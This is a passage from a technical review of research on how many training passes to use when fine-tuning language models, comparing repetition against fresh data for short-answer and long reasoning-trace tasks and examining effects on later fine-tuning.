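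Fauber also used a different measure, counting only the reference name as correct. His model therefore lost nothing by becoming very confident in that wording, whereas an assistant's answer can be good in many wordings. He did not try to preserve the model's other abilities. He expected repeated passes to erase some of them and accepted this because he wanted a specialist, so the IFEval decline that limited Baseten's recommendation would not have counted against his model.

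Even here, extra passes could not fully replace more data. Fauber ran the same sweep with 10,000 examples and concluded that the model needed at least 100,000 to reach a reasonable share of exact matches. This result, measured with a task score instead of a loss, supports Baseten's preference for fresh examples.

Too many passes can hurt small models, though. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following data. That is within the range of Baseten's sets (about 0.8 to 15 million trained tokens each). They chose the number of passes for each domain by validation loss, which rose after a certain number of passes. They had to rely on loss because models this small did no better than chance on the usual benchmarks.

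Kotha and Liang then lowered the loss on the target domain by mixing fresh general web text, of the kind the model had seen in pretraining, into fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to match the best result. The general text may help because it interrupts memorization, as updates on unrelated text did in the Pythia models. Using a single learning-rate schedule for pretraining and fine-tuning together, with a sharp drop at the end, had a larger effect, equivalent to having 2.77 to 9.92 times as much target data, depending on the domain. The best number of passes under one schedule may therefore not be the best under another.

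#### Counting updates instead of passes

These studies disagree partly because they count in passes. The table converts each pass into updates, using the reported batch sizes. The Baseten figure is for a batch size of eight, which Baseten used for leasing and security.

| Study | Model parameters | Examples | Updates per pass | Validation loss | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3 to 175 billion | 12,725 | About 400 (1,600 for the largest) | Worse after 1 pass | Better with more passes, in a 16-pass run |
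| Zhou and colleagues | 65 billion | 1,000 | 31 | Rose during training | Chosen by hand from passes 5 to 10 |
| *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 8 billion | 5,000 | 625 | Lowest by about 2 passes | Held through 8 passes |
| Fauber | 125 million | 100,000 | 25,000 | – | Rose until about 40 passes |

LIMA's whole run of 15 passes took about 470 updates, fewer than a single Baseten pass. Its chosen checkpoints had processed between 5,000 and 10,000 examples, counting repeats, about as many as in one or two passes over Baseten's data. So "five to ten passes" and "about two passes" can describe similar amounts of training. A developer with 1,000 examples who followed the two-pass rule would stop after about 60 updates at LIMA's batch size, probably too few for the model to learn the style.

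This is only part of the explanation, and what the model has to learn clearly matters too. Fauber's 40 passes come to a million updates, and InstructGPT's 16 passes covered more than 200,000 examples, counting repeats.

### Training on the prompt as well as the answer

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict the prompt as well as the answer, excluding from the loss only the fixed markers that show where each begins.

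They expected this to reduce overfitting, especially with short answers. In one of their datasets, the average prompt has 217 tokens and the average answer only 8. A model trained on the answers alone has very little text to learn from and can quickly fit all of it. With the prompts included, the answers make up less than 4% of the training targets, and the rest is varied text that the model has to keep predicting well.

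They tested the idea mainly on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, comparing training on the answers alone with training on the prompts as well. They usually trained for two passes, but used ten for the LIMA data. After training on LIMA, the model that had also learned the prompts had a higher average loss on the training answers (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on answers from Tulu V2, a much larger mixed collection (1.17 against 1.32). When given the training prompts again, models that had also learned the prompts produced answers that overlapped less with the training answers on all seven datasets compared. Overlap is only a rough sign of memorization for datasets with short answers, because a model that gets an eight-token answer right will match the reference.

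The effect on quality varied by dataset, as the results for three of them show. The general score is the average over 18 standard language benchmarks, and the base model scored 49.3. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 1.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with DaVinci003's.

| Training data | Average prompt and answer (tokens) | General score, answers only | General score, with prompts | Win rate, answers only | Win rate, with prompts |
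|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA (1,030 examples) | 42 and 443 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1% | 32.9% |
| Subset of Dolly (9,229) | 17 and 57 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| Subset chosen for multiple-choice knowledge questions (13,533) | 217 and 8 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4% | 9.8% |

Training on the prompts barely changed the win rate on the LIMA data, where the prompts add less than a tenth to the number of training tokens. It helped more on the other sets. Shi and colleagues also compared training with and without the prompts after different numbers of passes. On the Dolly subset, the model trained on prompts had the higher win rate throughout, while on LIMA the win rates were similar. Scores on the general benchmarks tended to fall less over repeated passes when the loss included the prompts.

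Shi and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy for overfitting, adding a penalty to the usual answer-only loss that grew as the model's predictions moved away from the base model's. On the LIMA data, this nearly restored the general score to that of the base model (49.26 against 49.32). But the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version that compares answers with GPT-4's, fell from 2.58% to 0.06%, because the penalty had prevented the model from learning to answer as an assistant, which was the reason for fine-tuning it. Training on the prompts gave up much less, though Shi and colleagues present it as an option for small datasets and short answers, not as a general replacement for masking.

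Shi and colleagues' results suggest that Baseten's limit of about two passes might depend on masking. The Baseten researchers trained only on the answers. For Qwen3, their prompts were on average 7 to 41 times as long as the answers, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments this kind of data benefited most from training on the prompts too. Doing so might delay the rise in validation loss and reduce the fall on IFEval. It might also do little, because Baseten's prompts were 5,500 to 20,000 tokens long, while the prompts in Shi and colleagues' datasets averaged at most about 1,150.

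## Can many passes over a few long reasoning traces beat more traces?

Unlike Baseten's customer data, which had long prompts and short answers, reasoning data pairs a problem of a few lines with a worked solution that can run to thousands of tokens. Developers who fine-tune on such solutions have chosen very different numbers of passes, and few have explained why.

Two of the best-known recipes use very small datasets. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their reasoning model s1 (2025) for five passes on 1,000 traces, and Ye and colleagues trained LIMO (2025) for 15 passes on a curated set of similar size. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites both models as evidence that a thousand or fewer well-chosen traces can often be enough. By contrast, DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 reasoning model for two or three passes on a large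 curated set before reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3 was trained for two passes on more than 2 million examples. Counting repeats, s1 trained on 5,000 examples and Olmo 3 on about 4.5 million. Kopiczko and colleagues, who collected these pass counts, note that developers usually report the number of passes as a detail of the recipe and don't test alternatives.

### The grid experiment

Kopiczko and colleagues tested alternatives by fine-tuning three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on traces from the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, which covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation. They drew nine subsets, doubling in size from 200 traces to 51,200. Each larger subset kept all the traces from the smaller ones and added new ones.

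They used a batch size of one and trained every combination of number of traces and passes, from 1 to 256 passes, that fitted within 51,200 updates. For each model, they tried several learning rates with a single pass over all 51,200 traces and used the one with the best benchmark scores for every other run. This favors the single pass, since the runs with many passes used a rate tuned for one pass.

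The scores come from three benchmarks. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are American mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA is a science test with 198 questions. Kopiczko and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem and four to each GPQA question, allowing up to 30,000 tokens per answer. Every row in the table uses 51,200 updates. Each cell gives the average accuracy on the three benchmarks, followed in brackets by the training token accuracy, which is the share of tokens in the training answers that the model ranks first.

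| Passes | Traces | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% (78.8%) | 18.9% (79.4%) | 16.2% (81.5%) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
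| 64 | 800 | 38.9% (100%) | 34.4% (100%) | 18.7% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Every model more than doubled its score between one pass and eight, a gain far larger than the noise expected from so few test problems. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA reasoning model, estimates that averaging 16 samples per problem leaves a standard deviation of 1.8 points on AIME 2024. By that standard, small differences such as those among the last four Olmo 3 rows mean little. Kopiczko and colleagues also list only one random seed, so their table doesn't show how much scores would vary if they repeated the training.

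Beyond 16 passes, the three models' scores diverge. Olmo 3 keeps its score up to 128 passes, Qwen3-8B loses seven points, and Qwen3-4B, which does best at eight passes, falls most of the way back to its starting score. Kopiczko and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's earlier peak to the smaller model memorizing faster. Qwen3-4B also had the highest learning rate of the three (3 × 10⁻⁵ against 2 × 10⁻⁵), chosen because it worked best in a single pass, and that rate may be too high for a hundred passes. The number of traces also falls from row to row, so the table doesn't show whether Qwen3-4B got worse because of too many passes or too little variety.

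Token accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of passes. Models that made 16 passes had nearly memorized their data, whether they trained on 200 traces or 3,200. Scores stopped rising at about the point of memorization, so Kopiczko and colleagues propose using token accuracy to decide when to stop adding passes. For the Qwen models, high token accuracy is better treated as a warning, because both models' scores fell after they had memorized all their data.

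They also checked whether the repetition made the models forget what they had learned in pretraining. They used MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Olmo 3 lost some accuracy after many passes over 200 traces, but less than after one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. The model doesn't have to write anything in this version of the test, so the result doesn't cover the kind of damage that Baseten saw in instruction-following.

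### More traces still help when the teacher is good

A second experiment measures how much extra passes and extra traces each help a developer with more computing time. Kopiczko and colleagues had two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, solve problems from a public mathematics collection. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on solutions from one or the other, with a budget of 6,400 or 25,600 updates. Each row of the next table has a fixed number of passes, so the larger budget uses four times as many traces.

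| Passes | 0.6B teacher, 6,400 updates | 0.6B teacher, 25,600 updates | 8B teacher, 6,400 updates | 8B teacher, 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 5.4% | 17.3% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 6.5% | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| 8 | 11.4% | 10.4% | 25.4% | 33.3% |
| 16 | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.1% | 35.5% |
| 32 | 21.6% | 20.2% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

With the stronger teacher, training on 1,600 traces instead of 400 raised the score at every number of passes. The gain was small at one to four passes but rose to eight or nine points at eight and 16 passes. So the claim in the study's title, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling*, holds for a fixed budget but not for a fixed number of passes.

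The table also shows that, at these scales, using extra computing time for the first few passes helps much more than using it for new data. Four passes over 1,600 of the 8-billion-parameter model's traces give 22.1%. Quadrupling the training gives 24.1% with four passes over 6,400 traces, but 35.5% with 16 passes over the same 1,600. Similarly, one pass over 6,400 traces gives 10.6%, which rises to 13.3% with four times the traces and 24.1% with four times the passes. After about 16 passes, only new data still helps.

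Adding more of the weaker teacher's traces brought no further improvement. The share of problems the student solved at least once in several attempts was slightly lower at the larger budget (49.5% at best, against 54.0%). Kopiczko and colleagues compare this with a known pattern in which a strong model trained by a weak one first surpasses its teacher and then, with longer training, starts to pick up the teacher's faults.

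### Tests by other groups

That experiment came from one group and used one seed and an unusual batch size of one, so its result might depend on details of the set-up. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. The data was 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions of up to 16,384 tokens from Qwen3-32B, including only solutions with a correct final answer.

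They trained three models for 640 updates each. The first made eight passes over about 2,500 examples in batches of 32. The second made one pass over all 20,480 examples, also in batches of 32, so it processed the same number of examples as the first. The third made eight passes over all 20,480 examples in batches of 256. The table also gives the base model's scores before fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | 1 pass, 20,480 examples | 8 passes, about 2,500 examples | 8 passes, 20,480 examples (larger batches) |
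|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.7% | 48.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.5% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 44.1% | 46.8% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 61.8% | 70.5% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 54.7% | 75.2% | 72.6% | 72.8% |

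Eight passes over an eighth of the data beat one pass over all of it on every benchmark in the table except HaluEval, by about 14 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on GPQA. The gap between one pass and eight for Olmo 3 in the grid experiment was larger, at 27 points on AIME 2024 and 18 on GPQA. Eight passes did better in both experiments, even though this one came from a different team and used a model twice the size and ordinary batches, so Kopiczko and colleagues' result was not caused by using a batch size of one.

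Ren and colleagues take the last column as evidence that more varied data still helps. They are probably right, and the results for the stronger teacher agree, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The third run used batches eight times as large, so it processed 163,840 examples in the same 640 updates, while each of the other runs processed 20,480. Some of its lead may come from this extra computation.

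Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA worked at a much larger scale, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics and coding problems. They used seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and for the two largest they measured scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench after each pass. The scores rose from the first pass to the fifth and levelled off between the fifth and the sixth. The largest dataset had nearly twice as many solutions per problem as the next largest, and the model trained on it scored higher after every pass, but both models' scores levelled off after the same number of passes.

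This result covers a case the grid experiment didn't test, several passes over a very large set. A model trained on more than 2 million traces kept improving for four more passes, so repetition still helped even when traces were plentiful. The curves don't show that repetition beats fresh data, because each further pass also meant more training.

More data raised the scores throughout this series too. Going from the second-largest dataset to the largest added eight points on AIME 2025 (41.3% to 49.3%). Liu and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the seven datasets and concluded that new problems helped more than new solutions to the same problems, but three constants fitted to seven data points are weak evidence. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on 128 sampled solutions to each of 500 problems worked about as well as fine-tuning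 on four to each of 16,000 problems, roughly the same total. They didn't compare training on new solutions to a problem with repeating the same solution.

The best number of passes may be lower if reinforcement learning follows. In their survey, Yu and colleagues report that several groups got better final results by starting reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint than from the one that scored best after fine-tuning. OpenAI's shorter fine-tuning of the InstructGPT models that went on to reinforcement learning is consistent with this. The NVIDIA results fit less well, since the model fine-tuned on more data still finished ahead, but its lead on AIME 2024 shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6 during reinforcement learning.

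### Learning to finish

In the grid experiment, the Olmo 3 model trained for one pass scored 11.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%. It scored this low because it often failed to answer. It finished only about 24% of its outputs within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes.

Kopiczko and colleagues broke the GPQA results down for three of the Olmo 3 runs, all with 51,200 updates.

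| Passes | Traces | Outputs that finished | Correct, of all outputs | Correct, of finished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

(The overall scores are two to eight points higher than the paper's main results for the same settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Accuracy hardly changed among the outputs that finished. Nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark came from more outputs reaching an answer instead of running on until the length limit.

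The extra passes seem to have taught the model more than when to stop. The outputs that the one-pass model finished were probably its answers to the easier questions. The 16-pass model finished almost everything, hard questions included, and its finished answers were right about as often. Replacing every unfinished output with a random guess among the four options would give the one-pass model roughly 31% and the 16-pass model roughly 40%, shrinking the gap from 27 points to about ten. By this estimate, failure to answer explains more than half of the advantage on GPQA, and the rest looks like better reasoning. The same adjustment wouldn't help on AIME, where a guess has one chance in a thousand of being right.

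Each trace ends once, so every run in the table trained on 51,200 endings, though the runs with more passes repeated the same ones. A model's failure to end its solutions therefore can't come from a lack of examples of endings, and the cause must lie earlier in the output. A model is likely to stop when it reaches something that looks like a conclusion, and a model whose reasoning keeps wandering never reaches one.

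Ren and colleagues observed this wandering while training Qwen3-14B. The length of its outputs rose sharply early in training, then slowly fell. The longest outputs came from the checkpoints with the worst scores, where the model repeatedly tried unproductive approaches. Later in training, it reached more correct answers with shorter solutions.

There is also some evidence that a model has to learn the few tokens that steer a long trace before it can stop wandering, and that these are harder to learn than the rest. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and then measured the loss on each token. About three-quarters of the tokens had a loss below 0.1, so the model predicted them almost perfectly. Much of the remaining loss was on words at which a solution changes direction, such as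 "Perhaps" and "Another". For a sample of these words, fine-tuning lowered the average loss from 3.54 to 1.53, so the typical probability rose from about 3% to about 22%.

Yu and colleagues found that it matters how strongly training pushes on the hard tokens. They compared the usual loss, $-\log p$, with an alternative that some researchers prefer, $-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradients of the two are related by

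$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p),$$

so the usual loss pushes a hundred times harder on a token when $p$ is 0.01, and hardly harder at all when $p$ is near 1. On solutions averaging about 9,000 tokens, models trained with the alternative loss did much worse. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer on average, against roughly 14,000 and 13,000 with the usual loss. A model that has learned the turning points badly seems to ramble. Extra passes may help for the same reason, by bringing the model back to the same turning points until it has learned them, but Yu and colleagues didn't vary the number of passes in this comparison.

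### Other explanations

Liu and colleagues suggest that the benefit of extra passes is "likely due to exposure bias", the mismatch that arises when agents learn from a teacher's history but act on their own history, including their mistakes. A model writing a long solution faces the same mismatch, and one bad step can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on.

The effect should grow with length. If a model makes a damaging slip once in every 1,000 tokens, it has a 96% chance of getting through a 38-token answer (the average length in OpenAI's demonstrations) without one, but only about a 5 in 100,000 chance of getting through 10,000 tokens. With one slip in every 10,000 tokens, the chance of a clean 10,000-token solution rises to 37%. Real reasoning models can notice some errors and go back, so their true chances are higher. Still, this is why sharper predictions could make almost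 no difference to short answers but decide whether long ones succeed. The same effect would also explain why scores improve as validation loss rises, since repeated passes lower the model's entropy, making it less likely to sample an odd token.

Liu and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and didn't test it. One test that takes little compute would be to sample from the one-pass model at a lower temperature, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely. If the extra passes only sharpen the model's predictions, this should close much of the performance gap.

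Kopiczko and colleagues instead think that the extra passes mostly draw out abilities the model already acquired in pretraining, much as Zhou and colleagues argued for LIMA. As evidence, they divided the traces from the 8-billion-parameter teacher by whether the final answer was right and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one group or the other, with 6,400 updates. After 16 passes, the model trained only on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025. The model trained on correct solutions scored 23.4%, 37.3% and 34.2%. More passes helped in both groups.

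If fine-tuning worked by teaching mathematics, wrong solutions should have done harm. But as Kopiczko and colleagues point out, the teacher probably fails more often on harder problems, so the wrong solutions may have contained more advanced work. Yu and colleagues reduced this difference by taking 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and sorting them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions, so that many problems could appear in both sets. On mathematics benchmarks, models trained on the incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. They also improved on the training problems, where Qwen3-4B rose from about 13% to 34.6% with incorrect solutions and 36.4% with correct ones.

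Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned on problems the model could already solve. They chose those that the base model got right in at least seven of eight attempts (444 problems for Qwen3-8B and 643 for Qwen3-14B) and sampled enough solutions to match the size of their usual training set. This improved benchmark scores about as much as fine-tuning on 3,000 random problems. Ren and colleagues used solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. These traces contain plenty of trial and error but almost no mathematics. Fine-tuning on them raised Qwen3-14B from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA. InternLM2.5-20B, whose base model was much weaker at mathematics, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME 2024, as one would expect if it had little mathematical ability to draw out.

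These experiments are good evidence that models learn a way of working from long traces more than they learn facts. This explains why 400 or 1,000 traces can be enough. It doesn't explain why seeing the same trace 16 times should work better than seeing 16 different ones, since the different traces demonstrate the same way of working. That needs another explanation, for instance that a model has to fit particular solutions closely before it can imitate the whole process.

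Ren and colleagues give the simplest explanation, that one pass is too little training. They first reproduced the common finding that fine-tuning on mathematics barely helps with other tasks. After one pass over their 20,480 examples, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had gained little on code and science and had got worse at following instructions. When they continued to eight passes, most of the scores outside mathematics dipped, then recovered and ended above the base model's. A developer who stopped after one pass would have evaluated the model during its worst period on those tasks. However, in their survey, Yu and colleagues cite one study in which performance outside the training domain rose first and fell later, and they suggest that the different tasks may explain the discrepancy.

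The token accuracies in the grid experiment are consistent with under-training. Olmo 3 ranked the right token first 75.7% of the time after one pass over 51,200 traces, and 98% of the time after 16 passes over 3,200 traces. Both runs made 51,200 updates, but the one-pass model had fewer chances to fit each solution closely. Kopiczko and colleagues report that they found no mechanism, and they leave open why a model that has memorized a few solutions word for word should be better at new problems.

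A closer fit to the training data doesn't always produce a better model, either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on correct solutions to the same 500,000 or so problems, written either by DeepSeek-R1 or by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Every model fitted the DeepSeek-R1 solutions much better, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 against about 0.6. But every model scored higher on mathematics after training on the gpt-oss solutions, by about five points on average for three of them and by 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Tripling the length of training didn't close the gap, nor did letting the models write up to 96,000 tokens. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions tended to jump from one idea to another without following any of them through, and the models trained on them learned to do the same. Training token accuracy can therefore help a developer choose between pass counts on one dataset, but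 not between datasets.

More training also stops helping at some point. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 16 passes over their 20,480 examples under three learning-rate schedules. With cosine decay, scores held steady or kept rising. With a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in the run. With a constant rate twice as high, nearly all scores fell, including those in mathematics, and the outputs began to grow longer again. The Baseten run with a constant learning rate followed the same pattern.

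Model size also matters. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes for the same eight passes, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse on every benchmark, even though its outputs stayed long. They conclude that a weak model copies the length of the traces without the reasoning. Something similar may have happened to Qwen3-4B in the grid experiment, where it had memorized 96% of its training tokens by eight passes and then got steadily worse.

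### Why fresh examples won in the customer tasks

These results seem to contradict the customer-task study, in which fresh examples beat repeated ones in all twelve comparisons at equal numbers of updates. That study differs from the work on reasoning traces in four obvious ways.

The training budget doesn't seem to be decisive. The twelve comparisons and the grid experiment both kept the number of updates and the number of examples processed constant. The grid experiment involved far more training in total, but repetition also did better with Ren and colleagues' 640 updates.

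The choice of measure matters a great deal. The twelve comparisons used validation loss. Kopiczko and colleagues found that validation loss rose substantially as Olmo 3 made more passes, even though accuracy improved. Judged by loss alone, repetition would have looked harmful in their experiment too. The two studies' loss results agree, so the disagreement is over whether loss indicates output quality. The Baseten researchers scored too few outputs to settle that for their own tasks, so repeated examples might have won there too on a measure that reflected what the customers wanted.

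Most of the proposed explanations depend on the length of the answers. Wandering, exposure bias and hard turning points all matter more over 10,000 tokens than over a few hundred. Ren and colleagues came closest to testing the role of length when they removed the reasoning from their mathematics data, leaving only the final summaries and answers. After eight passes on this version, Qwen3-14B reached 17.0% on AIME 2024, against 66.0% with the full traces. This shows that the benefit of fine-tuning lies in the long part of the answer. But they didn't compare repeated with fresh examples for the short version, so their results don't show whether repetition loses its advantage when answers are short.

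The starting models probably differed too. The Qwen3-8B that Baseten tuned scored 0.78 on IFEval before tuning, while the base version scored about 0.55 in Ren and colleagues' tests, so Baseten most likely started with a version that could already follow instructions. Such a model can already finish an answer. If learning to finish accounts for more than half of the gain from repetition, as the GPQA figures suggest, such a model has much less to gain. Kopiczko and colleagues and Ren and colleagues started only from base models, so neither group has tested this. Repeating the grid experiment on an instruction-tuned model would be a simple test, and the result would matter to most developers outside the large laboratories, who usually start from a model that someone else has already tuned.

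## What do extra passes cost outside the trained task?

Almost every score so far was measured right after fine-tuning, on tasks close to the training data. The exceptions are the IFEval scores, which fell with extra passes in the Baseten runs, and the MMLU scores, which Olmo 3 mostly kept after many passes over long traces. But a fine-tuned model often goes through more training, answers factual questions that nobody tested, and may have memorized text that its developer wants to keep private. Extra passes can do harm in all three cases without changing the score on the trained task.

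### Reasoning that breaks at the next stage

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested whether reasoning trained on repeated solutions survives later, unrelated fine-tuning. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, already solved 94.7% of the test set, 221 of the harder questions in MATH-500. Sheikh fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to other mathematics problems. The model learned almost nothing new from them, so any later difference between the trained models should come from how often each solution appeared.

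Every model was trained with LoRA for 140 updates on batches of 32 solutions. The "drilled" model trained on 579 solutions, one per problem, an average of 7.7 times each. The "once-trained" model made one pass over 4,480 solutions to different problems. A "fresh-solution" model trained on the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution nearly every time. If the drilled model did badly because it had trained on few problems, the fresh-solution model would do badly too.

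Sheikh then trained each model again on material that doesn't teach mathematics. The most realistic stage was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written answers, at the same learning rate as the reasoning training. Two stress tests ran for 20 updates at three times that rate. One used 640 of the same instructions, and the other used short programming puzzles with answers that show no reasoning, which trains the model to skip its own.

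| Reasoning training | Before the later stage | After one pass of instructions | After instruction stress test | After bare-answer stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled, 1.1 passes | 95.4% | – | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Drilled, 3.3 passes | 95.1% | – | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Drilled, 7.7 passes | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
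| Fresh solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharpened (explained below) | 93.1% | – | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Before the later stage, the drilled model scored about the same as the others. Afterwards, it had lost 9 points in the realistic stage and far more in the stress tests, while the once-trained and fresh-solution models had lost almost nothing. The gaps between the drilled and fresh-solution models in the two stress tests were 36 and 73 points. Sheikh had said in advance that gaps of at least 20 points in both tests would count as evidence that repeated text was the cause.

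Sheikh helped the models get these scores by starting each response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so that it always reasoned before answering. Without the marker, none of the 9B models Sheikh checked reasoned after the instruction stress test, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. A user who doesn't force the model to reason would see a large loss after either kind of training, and the drilled and once-trained models would be about 10 points apart instead of 35.

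The learning rate of the later stage mattered more than its length. At the original rate, the drilled model lost 10 to 13 points more than the once-trained model whether the stage lasted 20 updates or 267. At three times that rate, the difference grew from 36 points after 20 updates to 55 after 60.

The recipes for s1 and LIMO repeat a stronger model's traces, so Sheikh also trained the model repeatedly on traces from gpt-oss-120b. Its score fell from 95.0% to 33.7% in the instruction stress test and to 1.1% in the bare-answer test, while models that saw each trace about once stayed above 94%.

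The drilled model did worse than the once-trained model in every repetition of the experiment, but the gap varied widely. In the instruction stress test, it lost 61 and 49 more points in two new runs with other problems, but only 13 more with a second set of 579 problems in the first run.

The number of passes that breaks a model also varies. The 9B model broke between 3.3 and 7.7 passes. After 3.3 passes, a 35-billion-parameter model from the same family had already lost 17 points in the bare-answer test, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano had lost 26 in the instruction test, though the version trained for one pass also lost 12. The five passes used for s1 fall in this uncertain range, and the 16 passes at which Olmo 3's scores levelled off in the grid experiment are well beyond it. Nobody has put the grid experiment's models through a later stage, so it's unknown how much of their gain from repetition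 would survive.

### How quickly the reasoning came back

The drilled model often failed by stopping early. After the bare-answer test, half of its responses stopped within 100 tokens, and its median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model. Sheikh first tried to make it continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever a response ended early or without an answer. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction test but only 6.5% after the bare-answer test.

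More training worked much better. One update on 32 solutions to new problems raised the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates raised it to 93.9%. The model that had fallen to 22.5% reached 92.8% after five updates. Twenty updates on reasoned replies to ordinary chat prompts, containing almost no mathematics, worked about as well. So the model had kept its mathematical ability but stopped using it. LoRA may have made recovery easier because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Sheikh didn't test full fine-tuning.

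Repeated passes make a model more certain of its preferred tokens, so this sharpening is an obvious suspect. Sheikh measured it on solutions that the base model had written. For a trained model with parameters $\theta$, the measure is

$$B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y_t)}{p_\theta(y_t)},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens scored, and $p_{\text{base}}(y_t)$ and $p_\theta(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the base model and the trained model give to token number $t$ after the text before it. $B$ is zero if the trained model finds the base model's solutions as likely as the base model does. It was 0.0004 for the once-trained model and 0.111 for the drilled one, which means that each token had become about 10% less likely on average. Most of the change (63%) came from positions where the drilled model kept the base model's first choice but was surer of it.

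To separate sharpening from repetition, Sheikh trained another model for one pass on solutions sampled at a lower temperature. Such samples contain more of the base model's most probable tokens, so training on them sharpens the model without repeating any text. This model's $B$ reached 0.082, about three-quarters of the drilled model's. The model still held up in both stress tests, so that much sharpening is not enough to cause the break.

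The control doesn't completely rule out sharpening, because damage could begin between 0.082 and 0.111. However, in an exploratory test on an arithmetic game, a model drilled alongside fresh samples from its starting model had a much lower $B$ than the other drilled models and still lost 27 points. Sheikh suggests that drilling might leave a model more sensitive to any later change in its weights, but hasn't tested this.

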